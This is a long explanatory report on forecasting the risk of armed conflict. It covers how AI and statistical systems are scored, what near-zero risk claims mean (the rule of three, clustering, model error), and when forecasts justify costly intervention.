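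| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 0.250 |
| Zero for every question | 0.125 |
| 25% for any rise, zero for a spike | 0.094 |

The last forecast uses base rates that nobody could have known exactly in advance, but it needs no information about any country. An AI system would have to beat it by a clear margin to show that it understood the conflicts. None of the spikes occurred, so the questions about them could not test whether a system recognised rare dangers. The agent in the study had no direct access to ACLED's data and relied on web searches.

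None of these tests compares a current language model with VIEWS, CAST or Conflictforecast.org on the same conflict questions. In other fields, Xu and colleagues find no clear evidence that language models project a series of numbers better than specialised models do. They cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model may be most useful for interpreting news and documents, with a statistical model supplying the starting estimate.

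### RAND's forecast for Iran

Governments may already be using AI forecasts that outsiders cannot check. In February 2026 the American research organisation RAND completed its Integrated Strategic Forecasting system. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted. When The Economist asked about a popular uprising in Iran, the system estimated a 20 percent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year.

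The forecast did not use classified intelligence, and RAND staff did not check the inputs or the result, which they would normally do for a government client. The Economist does not explain how the system reached its figure, and the system appears to have no published record of accuracy.

The Economist notes that 20 percent was higher than many experts would have said, but it was close to the market price. On 4 May, ten days before the article appeared, Polymarket gave a 19 percent chance that the regime would fall before 2027, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* (2026). The two forecasts may not be directly comparable, because forecasters might disagree about whether the regime had been replaced if the Revolutionary Guards seized power but kept the Islamic Republic's name.

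The outcome will be weak evidence of how well RAND's system forecasts. If the regime survives the year, a forecaster who gave it a 5 percent chance of falling will have assigned 95 percent to the correct outcome, compared with RAND's 80 percent, which only slightly favours the lower forecast. If the regime falls, RAND will look better, but one success could easily be luck. Readers could judge the system only if RAND published many dated forecasts, including the ones that turned out badly.

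### From general skill to rare violence

A good record on a wide range of questions is some evidence that a system can find relevant information, choose sensible base rates and avoid overreacting to the news. These skills should help with conflict too. They might help most in countries that have been at peace for a long time, where Mueller and Rauh found news coverage far more informative than past violence. But this is still a guess, because a system that answers questions about inflation or company results well may not be able to recognise the early signs of a rebellion.

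Large errors on rare events can also have little effect on an overall Brier score. Suppose 25 of 500 questions are about possible outbreaks, each with a true risk of 1 percent, and a system forecasts 5 percent for each. Overstating the risk fivefold would raise its expected score over all 500 questions by only 0.00008. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 250 times as large.

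ForecastGym excludes questions that the market prices below 10 percent or above 90 percent when they are selected. On the remaining questions, when Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability near 5 percent, the event happened 38 percent of the time. Traders had recently considered all of these events uncertain, so the model's low forecasts often differed from market prices. The model might be much better calibrated on countries that everyone expects to stay peaceful, but ForecastGym cannot measure this.

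A language model also needs someone to ask it the right question, and people write questions about crises they have already noticed. VIEWS, by contrast, produces a forecast for every country each month. A language model could do the same. The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so one question a month for each of 190 countries would cost about $270. If researchers published these forecasts alongside those of the statistical systems and scored the long-peaceful countries separately, they could find out whether language models give earlier warning of new violence. Only a few percent of such countries have an outbreak in any year, so a clear answer would take several years.

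## What a claim of near-zero risk can mean

Most countries have no conflict deaths in a typical month, and forecasts for them are usually close to zero. An official who reads such a forecast might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that war will not break out, that it has not broken out in similar places, or that there is no need to prepare for it.

### Five different claims

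"Near-zero risk" can express at least five claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The country ranks low | 150th of 165 countries | A record of ranking later outbreaks above peaceful cases |
| The model's output rounds to zero | "0 deaths expected next month" | The unrounded figure, and how often violence followed similar figures |
| Violence has been rare in similar cases | 2 outbreaks in 1,000 country-years | A stated comparison group and reliable records |
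| The data rule out a higher risk | "Below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence" | Enough independent cases |
| The risk is too small to act on | "We don't need an evacuation plan" | The cost of acting and the harm that violence would do |

A low rank gives no information about the level of risk. If the risk of war doubled everywhere, every country would keep its rank.

A map that shows whole numbers rounds a forecast of 0.04 deaths to zero, even if the forecast reflects a small chance of a massacre. Hegre and colleagues note that single-number forecasts tend to cluster around no violence, because severe tension can take a long time to turn into fighting. Even a forecast made up of 1,000 possible death counts cannot express a probability between zero and 0.1 percent.

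A low observed frequency is only as reliable as the records behind it. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. In conflict data, a month may have no recorded deaths because it was peaceful or because no reporter could reach the area.

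Whether a risk is too small to act on also depends on how much harm the event could do. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, warns against confusing an event's probability with its expected harm, a serious mistake for events like wars, whose death tolls are heavy-tailed.

### The rule of three

An upper bound is the claim that a forecaster can derive most directly from a quiet record. Suppose there are n independent cases, each with the same risk p, and no outbreak has occurred in any of them. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

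(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had operated on a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

| Quiet cases | 95 percent upper bound |
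|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A thousand quiet cases therefore support only the claim that the risk is below 0.3 percent. If the monthly risk were 0.2 percent, the average Mueller and Rauh found after ten years of peace, 1,000 country-months would still pass without an outbreak about 13 percent of the time. To claim an annual risk below 0.01 percent, a forecaster would need 30,000 quiet country-years, or about 158 years of records for 190 countries.

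A single country's history is even weaker evidence. Ten years of peace give an upper bound of about 26 percent on the annual risk, calculated with the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few cases. Counting the same decade as 120 months adds no evidence. It lowers the bound to about 2.5 percent, but that is a monthly risk, which again comes to about 26 percent over twelve months.

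### An upper bound is not an estimate

The rule of three gives the highest risk reasonably compatible with the data, but the most likely risk may be far lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has happened in n cases. For 1,000 quiet cases, this gives 0.04 percent, compared with the rule of three's upper bound of 0.3 percent.

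A formula that uses only n ignores what people already know. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and 167 patients have received the new one without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a range of plausible risks centred on the old agent's record and update it with the new data. Their estimate is 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the true risk is below 0.11 percent.

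A conflict forecaster might start with a monthly risk of 0.2 percent for a country at peace and give this estimate the same weight as 500 months of data containing one outbreak. If the country then stays at peace for another 120 months, the estimate becomes 1 in 620, or 0.16 percent. The decade of peace lowers the estimate by only about a fifth. The weight of 500 months is a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who chose 100 months with the same starting risk would arrive at 0.09 percent.

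Winkler and colleagues found that the choice of starting assumptions matters especially when no event has occurred. Even assumptions that statisticians consider neutral led to very different answers. One common choice treats every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before seeing the data, which produces almost the same upper bound as the rule of three. This is implausible for a peaceful country, because it assumes that the monthly risk of war is as likely to be above 50 percent as below it.

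### Why 1,000 quiet months are not 1,000 cases

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but months in the same country are not. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the risk in peaceful countries generally and has 100 quiet months from each of ten countries. The hundredth month from Norway adds some information about Norway but very little about other peaceful countries.

Researchers who study students in classes or patients in clinics have the same problem. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction:

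design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, such as the months from one country. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases in the same cluster are no more alike than cases in different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number. For ten countries with 100 months each, the results are:

| ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on monthly risk |
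|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 336 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference because each country contributes so many months. In the last row, all the months from a country are identical, so only the number of countries matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* likewise explains that if all the patients at a clinic were the same, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

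The formula is only a rough guide here because researchers designed it for planning studies, not for events that have never happened. Forecasters also cannot estimate ρ from a record with no outbreaks, so they have to use a larger set of countries that includes some.

Events that affect many countries at once further reduce the effective number of independent cases. Suppose 100 countries have no risk of war in ordinary years, but a regional upheaval occurs on average once every 20 years and gives each country a 10 percent risk that year. The average risk is 0.5 percent a year. A given decade has a 60 percent chance of including no upheaval. The forecaster would then have 1,000 country-years without war and an upper bound of 0.3 percent, which is below the true average risk. If the cases were independent, a risk of 0.5 percent would produce 1,000 country-years without war less than 1 percent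 of the time.

The Arab Spring was an upheaval of this kind, and Hegre and colleagues found that PRIO's 2011 forecasts missed some broader regional shifts. Adding more countries to the data would not have solved this problem if they had all been through the same quiet years. The forecaster needs a longer record, or one from regions that have had different upheavals.

### How small risks add up

A risk that seems negligible for one country in one month can become large over a longer period or a larger group. If each country has a constant monthly risk of 0.2 percent, and outbreaks are independent, the chance of at least one outbreak is:

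| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 100 countries | 18% | 91% | almost 100% |

Each figure is 1 − 0.998^k, where k is the number of country-months. For 100 countries over a year, k is 1,200.

An embassy in one of these countries could reasonably treat war next month as very unlikely, but an international agency responsible for all 100 should expect about 2.4 outbreaks a year. A single outbreak would not show that the forecast for that country had been too low, because a few of the 100 countries will have outbreaks in most years even if every forecast is correct.

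The 91 percent figure holds only if outbreaks are independent. If they tend to cluster, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower, but the chance of many at once is higher. Suppose all the outbreaks occur in one especially bad year out of ten, when each country has a 24 percent risk. The average is still 2.4 outbreaks a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year is only about 10 percent. The bad year would bring about 24 outbreaks, far more than an agency could handle if it had planned for two or three.

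Upper bounds do not add up the way risks do. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several worst-case figures gives a much more pessimistic result than intended. Suppose 100 similar countries have each been at peace for 50 years. The rule of three gives each an upper bound of 6 percent a year, and adding these bounds gives as many as six outbreaks a year. But if the countries are independent and similar enough to pool, they provide 5,000 country-years of peace. The upper bound is then 0.06 percent a year for each country, or 0.06 outbreaks a year for the whole group, which is a hundred times lower than the sum of the separate bounds.

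### When the model itself may be wrong

A forecast of 0.01 percent is usually the risk if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that users also have to consider the possibility that it isn't. They express this with a basic formula of probability theory:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Suppose a model gives a country a 0.01 percent risk of civil war next year, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is badly wrong about that country. If it is wrong, the risk is 2 percent, roughly the share of all country-years in which civil war broke out in Mueller and Rauh's 2016 study. The combined risk is:

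0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.1095%

That is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the model's figure. More than 90 percent of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The same correction hardly affects higher forecasts:

| Model's forecast | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.58% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0 | 0.10% |

With these assumptions, the combined risk cannot fall below 0.1 percent, however low the model's forecast is. A more precise model would lower that minimum only if it were also less likely to be badly wrong.

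A 5 percent chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is a lower limit on the share with serious flaws. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many of these were rounding or copying mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in four of the 12 civil war studies they checked.

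Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, of modelling and of theory. Conflict forecasting offers examples of all three:

- **Calculation:** the software behind the 2022 VIEWS models assigned the deaths of the whole Rwandan genocide to a single month.
- **Modelling:** a model of civil war can give a country a low risk while a neighbour prepares to invade it.
- **Theory:** most systems assume that the future will resemble the past. *From Newswire to Nexus* argues that such models have very little ability to detect an escalation before it appears in the data, so a low forecast partly reflects the assumption that a quiet history will continue.

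An error in the argument does not necessarily mean the danger is greater. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis that put the risk of a particle accelerator in the United States destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning, but their corrected analysis gave a lower risk, below 1 in a trillion.

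The result therefore depends heavily on the risk if the model is wrong, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that risk were 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, the combined risk in the civil war example would be 0.0105 percent, close to the model's own figure. Ord and colleagues' argument is easier to apply to wars than to untried physics experiments, because base rates offer a reasonable starting point for conflict forecasts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No record of past cases could test a number that small, and the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is certainly much larger.

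A second model helps if its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models both give a risk of 0.01 percent, and each has a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong. Suppose also that the true risk is 2 percent if both are wrong and 0.01 percent otherwise. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent, and the combined risk falls to about 0.015 percent. Agreement between VIEWS and Conflictforecast.org is less reassuring than this because both rely on UCDP's records. If UCDP missed the early violence in a country, both forecasts could be too low.

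### Choosing the lowest forecasts

Low forecasts can also be too low when a model has no overall bias. *Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) simulated an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.1 percent. For any given true risk, the estimates were right on average. Yet about 0.4 percent of the bonds they bought defaulted, four times the estimate.

The lowest forecasts tend to understate risk because selecting them also selects for errors that made them too low. Suppose every province has a true risk of 1 percent, but random errors lead a model to give half of them 0.1 percent and the other half 1.9 percent. The average forecast is right, but an aid agency that sends staff only to the provinces with the lowest forecasts will face ten times the risk it expects.

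James and colleagues' simulation spread the true risks evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but conflict risks are distributed very differently. The size of the error in their example therefore does not apply to countries, but the direction should. The lowest forecasts in a list will tend to be too low because they include cases whose risk the model happened to underestimate.

James and colleagues, like Jewson, judge errors near zero by ratio. A patient considering surgery might accept a 0.01 percent risk of death but not a 1 percent risk, although the two are only about one percentage point apart. A family deciding whether to leave a city might draw the same distinction.

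### The 10 percent risk of war in the United States

Nygård and colleagues reported PRIO's figure of about 10 percent a year for the United States in February 2021, after months of public discussion about a possible American civil war. The quiet years from 2010 to 2018 are compatible with that figure, but also with much lower ones. If years are independent, the chance of such a record depends on the annual risk as follows:

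| Constant annual risk | Chance of nine quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 3% | 76% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 4% |

Nine quiet years are good evidence against a risk of 30 percent a year but weak evidence against a risk of 10 percent. Someone who initially considered 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely should still give the 10 percent figure about a 30 percent chance of being right. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of seeing only quiet years would fall below 5 percent after 29 years, and relying on a record that long would assume that conditions in the United States had stayed the same for a generation.

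The definition of the event could also affect the test. UCDP lists the American conflict with al-Qaeda under the United States, so a forecaster who counted that conflict might not score all nine years as quiet. A forecaster predicting civil war on American soil would have to exclude it from both the outcomes and the history used to estimate the risk.

A better test would check calibration across all the country-years that the model put at about 10 percent risk. But this would test the model's forecasts for the group, not its forecast for the United States. Suppose there were 100 such country-years, 90 with a true risk of 1 percent and 10 with a true risk of 91 percent. The average risk would be exactly 10 percent, but the forecast would be wrong for every one of them.

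### Whether one country has a true risk

The last example assumes that each country has a true risk of its own. The statistician Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, doubts that individual risks exist. He considers the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can find the death rate among people of the same age and sex, then add smoking, diet and exercise. Each addition changes the rate and leaves fewer people to compare with Sam, and if the insurer keeps going, only Sam will be left. The probability therefore depends on which group the insurer chooses, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

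In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they usually differ. Similarly, a forecaster estimating the risk of civil war in the United States could use the country's own past or the record of other countries. Those could be wealthy democracies, which have had few civil wars, or countries with large populations, which have had more.

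Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, hold that a single event can have an objective tendency to happen, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Dawid objects that this view offers little guidance on how to measure the tendency, except by using the frequency of similar events.

Dawid instead begins with forecasts for individual cases and tests them against outcomes. The forecasts should be calibrated overall and within any subset that could be chosen in advance using the same information. A weather forecaster, for example, should be right on average about Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. A conflict forecaster could check calibration for countries with an election due or a war in a neighboring country. Dawid shows that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and pass every such test, they must eventually agree.

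This result gives forecasters a reason to prefer some probabilities to others, but it applies only in the long run, so the forecast for any single country could change without affecting it. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass all the tests. Two forecasters with different information can also both be well calibrated while giving the same country different probabilities. In the group of 100 country-years, a forecaster who could not tell the safe countries from the dangerous ones would be right to give each of them 10 percent, while a better-informed forecaster would be right to give the safe ones 1 percent and the dangerous ones 91 percent.

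On Dawid's view, PRIO's figure is best read as describing countries that look like the United States in the model's data. It could be a sound use of those data and still be a poor guide for someone who knows much more about American politics. But Dawid also notes that forecasts become harder to keep calibrated as they draw on more information, so it can be worth using only a few characteristics. Conflict forecasters have a strong reason to do this because there are only a handful of new outbreaks a year.

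### The cost of raising every low number

Raising every low probability to be on the safe side would hide real differences between countries. According to Hegre et al., an early version of the combined VIEWS model was well calibrated on average but hardly ever gave a probability below 5 percent, so it did a poor job of separating low-risk cases from high-risk ones. The team revised the system partly to fix this.

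Suppose that 150 countries have an annual risk of 0.2 percent and 40 have a risk of 5 percent. About 2.3 outbreaks should occur in a year. If a cautious forecaster raises every lower forecast to 5 percent, the forecasts add up to 9.5 outbreaks, and all 190 countries look equally dangerous. An agency that responds to every forecast of 5 percent or more would have to spread its staff across all of them. It would also see so many false alarms that it might start to ignore the forecasts.

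Upper bounds can make the smaller of two risks look larger. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule of three can make side effects that nobody observed in trials appear more common than they are. If 3,000 patients take a drug, a side effect that none of them had gets an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, while one that a single patient had might be listed at 1 in 3,000. Similarly, a new state with only ten years on record, all peaceful, would have an upper bound of 26 percent a year and could appear more dangerous than a country with a recent war.

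A cautious estimate of a test's error rate can also lead people to underestimate a danger. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three put the test's false positive rate at no more than 0.023 percent. Using that upper bound, Casey had a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, her chance was 5.3 percent, almost three times as high.

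A conflict analyst could make the same mistake with a warning sign such as a sudden call-up of army reserves. If the analyst deliberately overstates how often call-ups happen without a war, the next one will seem less alarming than it should. Winkler and colleagues recommend that forecasters be candid instead of conservative, reporting their best estimate and the full range of uncertainty and leaving decision-makers to allow for the harm that could follow.

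This is consistent with Ord and colleagues' correction if forecasters apply it case by case. Suppose every country has the same 5 percent chance of model error and the same 2 percent fallback risk, meaning the risk if the model is wrong. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.05 percent then become 0.10 and 0.15 percent, and a fiftyfold difference shrinks to about 1.5-fold. Using a separate fallback risk for each type of country would preserve more of the difference, because a wealthy country with a long peace should have a lower fallback risk than a poor one with a recent war.

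### Wording a forecaster could defend

A defensible claim of low risk names the event, the period, the comparison group and the upper bound, and it explains what would change the estimate. For an imaginary country, it might read:

> We estimate about a 0.3 percent risk that UCDP will record a new state-based conflict over this country's government or territory in 2027, with at least 25 deaths. We compared the country with 30 others with similar incomes and at least ten years of peace. None had a new conflict in the following 20 years. Because years in the same country are alike, we treat these 600 country-years as about 150 independent cases. With that few cases, we cannot rule out an annual risk as high as 2 percent. We would raise the estimate if the army split, a major party rejected an election result or fighting spread from a neighbouring country.

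The figure of 150 comes from the design effect, with 20 years for each country and a correlation of 0.16. The rule of three then gives the upper bound of 2 percent, and Quigley and colleagues' formula gives the estimate of 0.3 percent. A reader who thinks the correlation should be higher, or that the comparison group leaves out relevant countries, can recalculate both numbers, which a statement such as "the model shows no significant risk of war" would not allow.

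The definition of the event has to match the data behind the estimate. Mueller and Rauh's monthly rate of 0.2 percent, for example, would be far too high for a conflict with at least 25 deaths, because it includes outbreaks with a single death.

The upper bound accounts only for chance variation within the comparison group, not for the possibility that 2027 will be unlike any of the 20 years in the data. If those years included no major regional upheaval, the forecaster should say so and should not present the 2 percent as a worst case.

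By listing the changes that would raise the estimate, the forecaster also commits in advance to revising it if they happen. If the army split, the forecaster would have to stop using peaceful countries as the comparison group and turn to the record of countries in a similar crisis, where the risk could be many times higher. Without such a list, an official might keep relying on the 0.3 percent figure after the conditions behind it no longer held.

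A single claim of near-zero risk will almost never be proved wrong, because peace is the likely outcome whether the true risk is 0.3 percent or 2 percent. But a forecaster who published one for each of 100 peaceful countries every year would have 1,000 after a decade. If the estimates averaged 0.3 percent and were right, about three outbreaks would be expected. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time if outbreaks were independent, so that many would be good evidence that the estimates were too low or that a shared shock had hit several countries at once.

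## When a forecast justifies action

A 5 percent risk of war can justify an expensive response in one country and none in another, because the decision also depends on the cost of acting, the harm a war would do and how much of that harm the action would prevent.

### The cost-loss threshold

Let p be the risk without action, L the harm if violence breaks out, C the cost of acting and e the share of the harm that the action prevents on average. The expected loss is pL if nobody acts and C + p(1 − e)L if somebody does. Acting is better when:

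C + p(1 − e)L < pL

C < p × e × L

p > C ÷ (eL)

Weather forecasters call this rule the cost-loss model. Suppose a war would do 100 times as much harm as an intervention costs, and one intervention in four prevents the war. Intervening is then justified if the probability of war is above 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4 percent. If only one in twenty succeeds, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

The newspaper-based civil war model described earlier had a precision of about 8 percent, which fell to 0.9 percent for an event ten times rarer. Both lists of warnings included 18 real outbreaks. If a government intervened after every warning, with one intervention in four succeeding, the results would be:

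| | 8% precision | 0.9% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 214 | 2,014 |
| Wars prevented | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harm prevented | 450 | 450 |
| Cost of interventions | 214 | 2,014 |
| Net gain | 236 | −1,564 |

The first list is worth acting on even though 11 of every 12 warnings are false. With the second list, even an intervention that always worked would cost more than the 1,800 of harm it prevented.

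Precision is an average across warnings, but the rule applies to each case separately. Suppose 50 of the 214 warnings carried a risk of 24 percent and the other 164 a risk of 3.7 percent. Acting on only the first 50 would raise the net gain from 236 to 250. The rule also works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A model trained on rebalanced data might output 80 percent when the real risk is 7.5 percent, which would wrongly justify an intervention with a threshold of 20 percent.

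### A threshold for 190 countries

Mueller and Rauh applied this reasoning to their 2021 forecasts of outbreaks one month ahead. They assumed that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage, and that a month's intervention costs $1 billion and has a 25 percent chance of success. Every forecast then leads to one of four expected costs:

| | Outbreak on the way | No outbreak on the way |
|---|---|---|
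| Intervene | $76 billion | $1 billion |
| Do nothing | $100 billion | $0 |

The $76 billion is the cost of the intervention plus a 75 percent chance of the full damage. Mueller and Rauh tested different thresholds on their forecasts for 2005 to 2020 and found that total costs were lowest at 4.7 percent, close to the rule's 4 percent. That threshold would have led to about 25 interventions a month, 16 percent of them just before an outbreak. With a success rate of 5 percent, the best threshold was about 20 percent, with around 10 interventions a month, and the total saving fell from $13 trillion to $1 trillion.

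These savings are probably much too high. Many of the outbreaks in Mueller and Rauh's data were small or continued an existing war. For comparison, they cite a World Bank estimate that the Syrian civil war cost $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. If the average outbreak caused $10 billion in damage, the threshold would be 40 percent with the more effective intervention, and no forecast could justify the less effective one.

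The model also makes intervention easier to justify in countries with recent violence. After ten years of peace, a country's monthly risk averages about 0.2 percent and would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that this creates pressure to react to recent violence, as governments already do. But they expect interventions to be much cheaper in countries without a recent conflict, where soldiers may not be needed. If mediation cost a tenth as much and worked as often, the threshold would fall to 0.4 percent.

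### Acting early or late

The 2021 model omits a government's option to wait and act later, and the possibility that a war, once started, will resume many times. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a model that compares early prevention with late de-escalation (reducing violence after it has begun).

*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), presents a model in which countries move between 12 stages of risk, with probabilities estimated from past data. It also describes a simpler version with four stages. A country at very low risk has a 97 percent chance of staying there for another quarter. A country with heavy fighting has to pass through stages in which war can easily resume before it can return to very low risk. In the model, interventions make moves towards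 peace slightly more likely and moves towards war slightly less likely.

Rauh and colleagues find that late action reduces the incentive for early action. Suppose a peacekeeping mission that costs 10 could cut the harm of a war from 100 to 50. The remaining harm and the cost of the mission would then total 60, and the threshold for the early intervention in the first example would rise from 4 to 6.7 percent. Prevention, by contrast, increases the incentive for late action, probably because ending a war is worth more if prevention can then stop it from resuming.

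The study's most striking result is that using forecasts is worth more than 60 percent of GDP. If this is the present value of all future gains compared with one year's GDP, then at a discount rate of 4 percent it equals about 2.4 percent of GDP every year, forever. The figure comes from a simulation, not from savings that any government has achieved. The IMF paper uses the same model and sets out the assumptions behind its own results:

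- **Damage:** a year in the most violent stage reduces GDP by 9.2 percent. Each death counts as a loss of $900,000 and each refugee as a loss of $100.
- **Cost:** interventions cost at least $3 per person per year, and more where more deaths are expected. Under the highest cost assumption, building institutions in a country with Pakistan's population would cost $164 million a quarter, compared with $9.45 billion for intervening in a full-scale war.
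- **Effectiveness:** interventions succeed in 2, 5 or 10 percent of cases.
- **Speed:** policymakers use monthly forecasts, start work within a quarter and make the best available choice at every later stage.

Under the middle assumptions, each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. An earlier World Bank study estimated $16. Returns fall sharply when Mueller and colleagues leave out conflict's damage to GDP, and under the most pessimistic assumptions intervening is justified in only four of the 12 stages.

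The damage estimates come from comparing a country's economy in violent and peaceful years. As the researchers acknowledge, a failing economy can also cause violence, so preventing a war might not recover all of the lost output. The value of $100 per refugee, by contrast, is too low because it covers only the UN refugee agency's spending, not the refugees' own losses.

The 60 percent figure should therefore fall if wars do less economic damage than the model assumes, or if governments respond slowly. It also matters that several of the researchers run Conflictforecast.org, whose forecasts the model uses. The researchers make a good case that forecasts could be worth far more than they cost, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

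### Whether interventions work

The best evidence that outsiders can reduce violence comes from research on peacekeeping. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2021) reviews this research and finds that almost all studies associate peacekeeping with longer peace after civil wars.

The UN chooses where to send its missions, so simply comparing countries with and without peacekeepers can mislead. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, Gilligan and Sergenti (2008) instead compared cases in which the UN intervened with similar ones in which it did not. They found that missions helped peace last after a war but found no effect while a war was still under way.

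*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) simulated a much larger UN effort between 2001 and 2013. It estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have saved 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping, or about $1.3 million per life. At the IMF paper's value of $900,000 per life, the lives saved would be worth $135 billion, less than the missions cost. As in the IMF paper, the economic case depends on the other damage that peace would prevent.

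Most peacekeepers arrive after a war has started or ended, so these studies provide little evidence about early prevention. Macedonia was a rare exception. UN troops were stationed there from the early 1990s until 1999 to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. No war broke out while they were present, but an insurgency began in 2001. The mission may have prevented a war, but perhaps none would have broken out without it.

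Mueller and colleagues compared countries with IMF programmes to others at similar risk, and estimated that the programmes reduced the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Unexpected improvements in government budgets also reduced violence, but spending cuts increased the risk. They cite separate research suggesting that power-sharing agreements can reduce violence by nearly half. However, countries that reach such agreements may already be more willing to make peace.

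Early prevention is hard to test because outbreaks are rare. Suppose a programme cuts a country's annual risk from 5 percent to 3.75 percent, preventing a quarter of outbreaks. A randomised trial would need about 4,200 country-years with the programme and 4,200 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Even if all 190 countries were at this level of risk and took part, the trial would last 44 years.

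Systematic knowledge of what prevents mass atrocities is also scarce, and many success stories are anecdotal, according to Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)* for the 2026 Data for Peace conference. The same agenda says early-warning datasets predict atrocities with 97 percent accuracy, but always forecasting no new mass killing would be about 99 percent accurate.

A government considering early prevention therefore has little basis for choosing between a success rate of 5 percent and one of 25 percent, although the choice changes the threshold fivefold. It could instead calculate the lowest success rate that would justify acting and judge whether that rate is plausible. For the list with 8 percent precision, the lowest rate is about 12 percent.

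### Who uses forecasts

Several governments and international bodies now pay for conflict forecasts or produce their own. They mostly use them to decide which countries deserve attention.

The British foreign ministry funded an earlier version of the dynamic model. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model* (2022) describes it as a "testing ground" for the ministry's internal debates. Officials can use it to set priorities among countries and identify critical periods. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked what the ministry was doing to strengthen the use of early warning. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the ministry cited £6.24 million for a UN fund that pays for crisis data, but did not mention any level of risk that would require a response.

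Germany's foreign ministry, which built the PREVIEW tool, helped organise a 2025 meeting of forecasters and officials. The meeting's report, the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025), describes a seminar on using forecasts to plan budgets and place supplies in advance. A working group of several Dutch ministries has a Risk Monitor that predicts whether conflicts will soon escalate, according to HCSS's *Conflict Early Warning Systems Annex* (2022).

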